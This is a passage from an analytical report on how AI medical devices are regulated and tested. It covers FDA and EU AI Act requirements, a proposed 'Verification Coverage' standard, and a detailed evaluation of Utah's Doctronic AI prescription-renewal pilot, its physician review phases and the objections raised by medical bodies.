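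National regulators differ in how much evidence they expect. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers and 19 official documents and found large differences between countries. Its descriptions of individual regulators need checking, because it presents the FDA's Software Precertification Program, a pilot that ended in 2022, as current.

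### The FDA's AI draft and plans for changes

The FDA's main guidance on AI devices was still a draft in April 2026. The agency had already authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices when it issued the draft, which covers their software, in January 2025. Danford (2025), in *FDA draft guidance addresses pulse oximeter accuracy, AI devices*, reported the agency's view that the document would be the first to give comprehensive recommendations for a device's whole life, from design to maintenance. For the fiscal year that ended in September, the FDA had placed the final version on its B-list of documents it will publish if resources allow.

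Rules for planned updates are more developed. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the FDA which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency finalised its recommendations for AI devices in December 2024, and guidance for all devices was on its 2026 A-list of higher-priority guidance.

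For the renewal tool, such a plan might allow the vendor to retrain the model on new records if the new version met the same limits on unsafe renewals in every stratum. It could not allow the vendor to extend the tool to diabetes drugs, because that would change the intended use. The plan should require fresh test records for each update.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to whether output testing is enough.

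Article 13 requires makers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, the known risks and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that provide information relevant to explaining the output.

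Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including protection against tampered training data. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

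These articles probably do not require makers to explain a model's internals. A hospital can interpret "send to a clinician" correctly if it knows what the answer means, which records the maker tested and how often the tool was wrong. The phrase "where applicable" also implies that some lawful systems will have no features for explaining their outputs. A strict regulator could still decide that an opaque tool is not "sufficiently transparent", and Article 13 sets no threshold for this.

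Two other articles support this reading. Article 74 makes white-box inspection a last resort, since authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess the system and tests and documents have proved insufficient. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but the deployer must explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and not to medical devices as such.

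None of the duties in Articles 13 to 15 applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Meanwhile, makers must still follow the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evaluation before sale and surveillance afterwards.

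### Advice for software testers

None of these laws specifies which inputs to test. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), is more practical, but it is a technical report, so it contains advice and no requirements that a tool could pass or fail.

Its black-box methods include combinatorial and metamorphic tests, described earlier. Another is back-to-back testing, in which testers give the same inputs to two systems and investigate every difference in the outputs. A hospital could compare the renewal tool with a simple set of written rules. If the tool renewed a prescription that the rules would have stopped, a physician could look at that record first. Testers don't need to know the right answer for every case, but the method misses any mistake that both systems make.

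The guidelines also cover white-box measures for neural networks, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active at least once during testing. Low coverage may reveal that the test records were too similar, but high coverage is much less informative, because a set of records could activate every unit without including a single transplant patient. The guidelines therefore don't endorse black-box testing alone, but they also don't offer a white-box measure that could replace tests on the right patients.

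### What the records of authorised devices show

Regulators' documents describe much more evidence than the public can usually find. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024) examined 521 FDA-authorised devices. It found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%), and only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Of these, 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested, and 1.9% linked to a scientific publication on safety and effectiveness. The lack of data on race and ethnicity is especially worrying because pulse oximeters have been found to be less accurate for people with darker skin.

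The 9% figure for monitoring after release comes from the same review. Konrad and colleagues give the count as 62 of 692 devices, but describe these in one place as having a prospective surveillance study and in another as having a surveillance plan. The difference matters because a maker can have a plan long before it has a study. The summaries also leave out confidential parts of each application, so the FDA may have seen evidence that the public hasn't. A hospital that has only the public summaries can't assume that the FDA saw more, and should ask the vendor for the full results.

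### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues reject explanation as the deciding condition for using AI and propose replacing it with a standard called Verification Coverage. The table lists the standard's six components, the evidence that would count for each, and the ratings Konrad and colleagues give to US medical regulation.

| Component | Evidence | US medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Share of real requests inside the declared scope | High |
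| Verifier strength | A way to check each output | High |
| Monitoring | A statistically valid surveillance plan | Low |
| Accountability | A named responsible party | High |
| Contestability | A documented way to appeal, with response times and outcomes | Medium |
| Revocation | Thresholds for withdrawal, and a named person who decides | Medium |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented for a particular deployment, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores. A tool with everything except monitoring would average 0.83, but its result is min(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) = 0, so it would not receive authorisation. A result of 1 only allows an institution to consider the tool.

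The strict rule is justified because an average would let a vendor make up for missing surveillance by writing a better appeals procedure, which would not reveal that the tool had started to fail. The rule is also clear about tasks where nobody can check the outputs. Konrad and colleagues would allow AI to support an accountable person in such tasks, but not to act alone.

Its weakness is in the scoring. A vendor could earn a 1 for monitoring with a plan it never carries out, and Konrad and colleagues do not say how much documentation is enough. They rate whole fields as high, medium or low but score each deployment as 0 or 1, and they give no rule for converting a "medium" to either score. They describe those ratings as an illustration, not a measurement.

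The proposal could also keep useful tools from patients. Konrad and colleagues say that lacking a surveillance plan would directly block authorisation. If the 9% figure described such plans, the rule would stop 630 of the 692 devices, some of which may be better than the care that would replace them. A regulator could avoid much of that harm by giving makers of existing devices a deadline to add a plan.

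A full set of 1s also does not show that a tool is accurate. A renewal tool that missed half of all unsafe requests could still have a declared scope, physicians able to check its answers, a monitoring plan, a responsible company, an appeals process and a withdrawal procedure. Konrad and colleagues intend the profile to accompany performance results, so a hospital using it would still have to set its own limit on unsafe renewals and test the tool against that limit.

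## Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing a real version of the renewal tool, built by Doctronic, a New York company that runs an online AI health assistant. The system assesses requests to renew about 190 drugs. Doctronic and the state signed an agreement in October 2025. The service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

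### What the system may do

The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days.

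The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a request to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication. For example, it must refer the request if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a physician.

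The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press reports disagreed about the number of reviews in the first phase. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported 250 in each drug category, while Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reported 250 overall. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients overall. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs moves to phase two separately, once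 pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The system's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, were among the study's authors. Utah officials said the study helped inform their decision to go ahead with the pilot, Medical Economics reports.

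The comparison of treatment plans seems to have been lenient. The plans matched in 496 consultations but the diagnoses in only 405, so in at least 91 consultations the plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. This may be reasonable for minor illnesses that need the same treatment. But because the plans so rarely counted as different, their match rate is weak evidence of how well the system makes difficult decisions.

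Even a stricter comparison would be weak evidence about renewals. A renewal requires checking whether something has changed to make the patient's existing treatment unsafe, such as failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a new drug. The study covered urgent-care consultations, where patients need treatment for a new problem, and did not test whether the system would notice such changes.

The state drew a similar distinction in May 2026, nearly five months after the service opened. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that urgent-care clinicians can partly make up for missing records by questioning and observing the patient. It says that past results matter most in long-term treatment, and that neither a prescription history nor one conversation with an AI reliably provides them.

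A better test before launch would have used several thousand past renewal requests, including many that physicians had refused for good reason. Without enough refusals, even a program that approved everything would agree with the physicians most of the time.

### The first five months

Utah published the pilot's first results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician then looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report these percentages without case counts, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table applies the percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

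| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician accepted the renewal as it stood | 22 |
| Send to a physician | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Send to a physician | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in the result. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation and a third-party check of the reported data, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical board.

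At least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second physician saw only the cases where the first wanted more information, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician who also read the other 655 cases would probably have questioned some of them.

The agreement rates also don't show how many doubtful requests the system caught. If the first physician's view is the reference standard, 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a physician's attention (193 + 65). The system referred 193 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. If the second physician's acceptance settles the disputed cases, 215 requests needed attention and the sensitivity is 90%. The state called the system's excess caution "appropriate and welcome", but the system also approved some requests that needed a physician's attention.

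### Requests for more information and harmful renewals

The 9% figure does not mean that 9% of the recommended renewals were dangerous. TechTarget gives laboratory results as an example of the information the physicians wanted. If a patient's missing potassium result turns out to be normal, the physician can approve the same renewal. But an abnormal result could be a reason to stop the drug, so the state needs to know what the physicians found when they checked.

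If 1 in 20 of the 65 requests for information would have revealed an unsafe renewal, there would be about 3 unsafe renewals among 720, or 0.45%. That is more than four times the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested earlier for severe errors. If none of the requests would have revealed one, the first physicians were more careful than necessary.

Doctronic used a published risk scale to rate the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about the pilot so far, but it is weak evidence about what would happen without clinician review, because a clinician had to authorise every prescription.

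### Scope and the cost of errors

The pilot is most tightly bounded in its scope, which covers a fixed list of drugs and only two main decisions. Its inputs are less tightly bounded because much of the information comes from a conversation with the patient.

The list also mixes drugs with very different risks. It includes melatonin, a sleep aid, and apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. An error rate that is acceptable for melatonin would be far too high for apixaban. The agreement, signed in October 2025, names three measures for phase one: the share of requests the system approves, its agreement with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The approval rate could rise if the system screened requests less carefully. The agreement sets no threshold for any of the measures, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy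 says its clinical pilots ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate. It also sets no separate limit on severe errors.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that full health records would add little safety because the pilot's drug list already excludes the drugs for which those records matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, lisinopril and spironolactone. The office says kidney tests are relevant to metformin and some blood-pressure drugs, and it proposes requiring a blood test for patients who take chlorthalidone, which is also on the list.

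### The reference standard and the steps

Physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention kidney disease, the system and the physician could both approve an unsafe renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Surescripts might show a specialist's recent spironolactone prescription, but it would not show last week's potassium result. It could also miss a pregnancy, an allergic reaction after one dose, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

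The physicians also reviewed recommendations the system had already made, which exposed them to automation bias. Independent physicians who read the full health record without seeing the system's answer would provide a better reference standard.

The office has recommended a change that could make such a test possible. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free video appointment, but it could still serve those who declined both. The office rejected a strict requirement partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For patients who share their records, physicians could compare the system's decision, made without the record, with the one they would make after reading it. The results might not apply to patients who decline, because they may have less regular care.

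The agreement requires step-by-step checks. Doctronic must log every decision point, and phase-one reviewers must assess the medication history, the screening for drug interactions and the questions about symptoms. But Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget report results only for the final decisions. Those results can't show how often the system missed a drug interaction but referred the patient for another reason.

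### What 250 cases can show

If physicians found no unsafe renewals among 250, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/250, or 1.2%. Fortune reports that Oskowitz expected the system to serve perhaps tens of thousands of patients in its first year. If it made 20,000 renewals, a 1.2% failure rate would mean 240 unsafe renewals.

The original rule would have provided even less evidence, because it also counted patients whose requests the system referred. If the system had recommended renewal for 72% of the first 250 patients, physicians would have reviewed only about 180 renewals, and the bound would have been 1.7%. The new rule counts filled prescriptions, which may not be independent. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 patients.

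The 250 cases average about 1.3 for each of the 190 drugs. Most cases will be for common drugs, so physicians might see no requests for many of the others. If only 10 of the 250 renewals were for drugs that prevent clots, and all 10 were safe, the failure rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26%.

Reviewing each group separately is a substantial improvement. If the state uses the nine drug classes on the agreement's list as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals, or 250 per class, before every group has moved to phase two. The clot-prevention class has only five drugs, so its 250 cases would average 50 per drug. The heart and blood-pressure class has about 40 drugs and would average about six cases each. Even 50 cases without an error would leave an upper bound of about 6% on a single drug's error rate.

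Small samples are one reason to use clinical knowledge as well as test results. The state has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the pilot's drug list after members of its medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about such drugs. Physicians could easily have reviewed 250 renewals without seeing a patient on flecainide. The state has also removed a headache medicine containing butalbital.

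Under the original plan, phases one and two could provide 1,250 reviewed renewals if the system referred nobody. If all were safe, the bound would fall to 0.24%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 safe cases. At 20,000 renewals a year, the monthly samples in phase three would add 1,000 to 2,000 cases annually, so reaching that total would take roughly another one to two years. During that time, patients would receive most renewals without a physician reviewing them.

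Changes to the system could delay this further. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians called some referrals overly cautious. The tuned system might also approve some requests that the earlier version was right to refer, so the count of clean cases should start again.

### Objections from doctors and the state's reply

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It objected partly on grounds of authority, saying that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live and that refills are a task for licensed practitioners. Better test results would not settle who should be allowed to decide on refills.

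The Board's other objection, about validation, was that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, it argued, patients could spend months or years on outdated treatment. Testers can measure whether the system notices a side effect or an interaction, but they would need to follow patients for longer to learn whether easier renewals lead people to miss useful appointments. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also raises this risk.

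The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the Board's role was advisory. Physician review of every renewal is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it is not evidence that phase two would be safe. The state and the Board have since formed a joint working group.

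The office also argues that ordinary renewals receive less scrutiny than the critics imply. Covering clinicians often approve them from a queue with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. This is a fair reason to compare the system with actual practice rather than with an ideal physician. But the office gives no error rate for either. It also concedes that the comparison with emergency departments and pharmacists is not a complete defence, because they can examine patients or talk to them in person.

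The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the Board in June. Its main objection is that agreement with reviewers does not by itself show that the system can safely act alone. It urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence from representative patients, including evidence on whether the system misses important problems or does worse for some groups. It also believes that AI should support physicians' judgement and not replace it. Accuracy alone can't answer this objection because it is about who should have authority.

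The College wants patients to understand the AI's role when they consent. The agreement already requires Doctronic to tell them that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain. But Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the physician who first prescribed the drug gets no alert about the renewal. Doctronic sends the renewal to Surescripts but leaves patients to tell their doctors. A doctor who knows the patient well may therefore not learn of an unsafe renewal in time to stop it.

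The College also asked who would be responsible for harm. In its terms of service, Doctronic said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

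Every prescription also names a licensed physician as the prescriber. But under the agreement, the state will not discipline physicians merely for being named on renewals the AI authorises, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, the patient may get the drug before the named physician has seen the request.

Seven months after the partnership began, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Its first term ends in October 2026, and the office has to decide whether to extend it.
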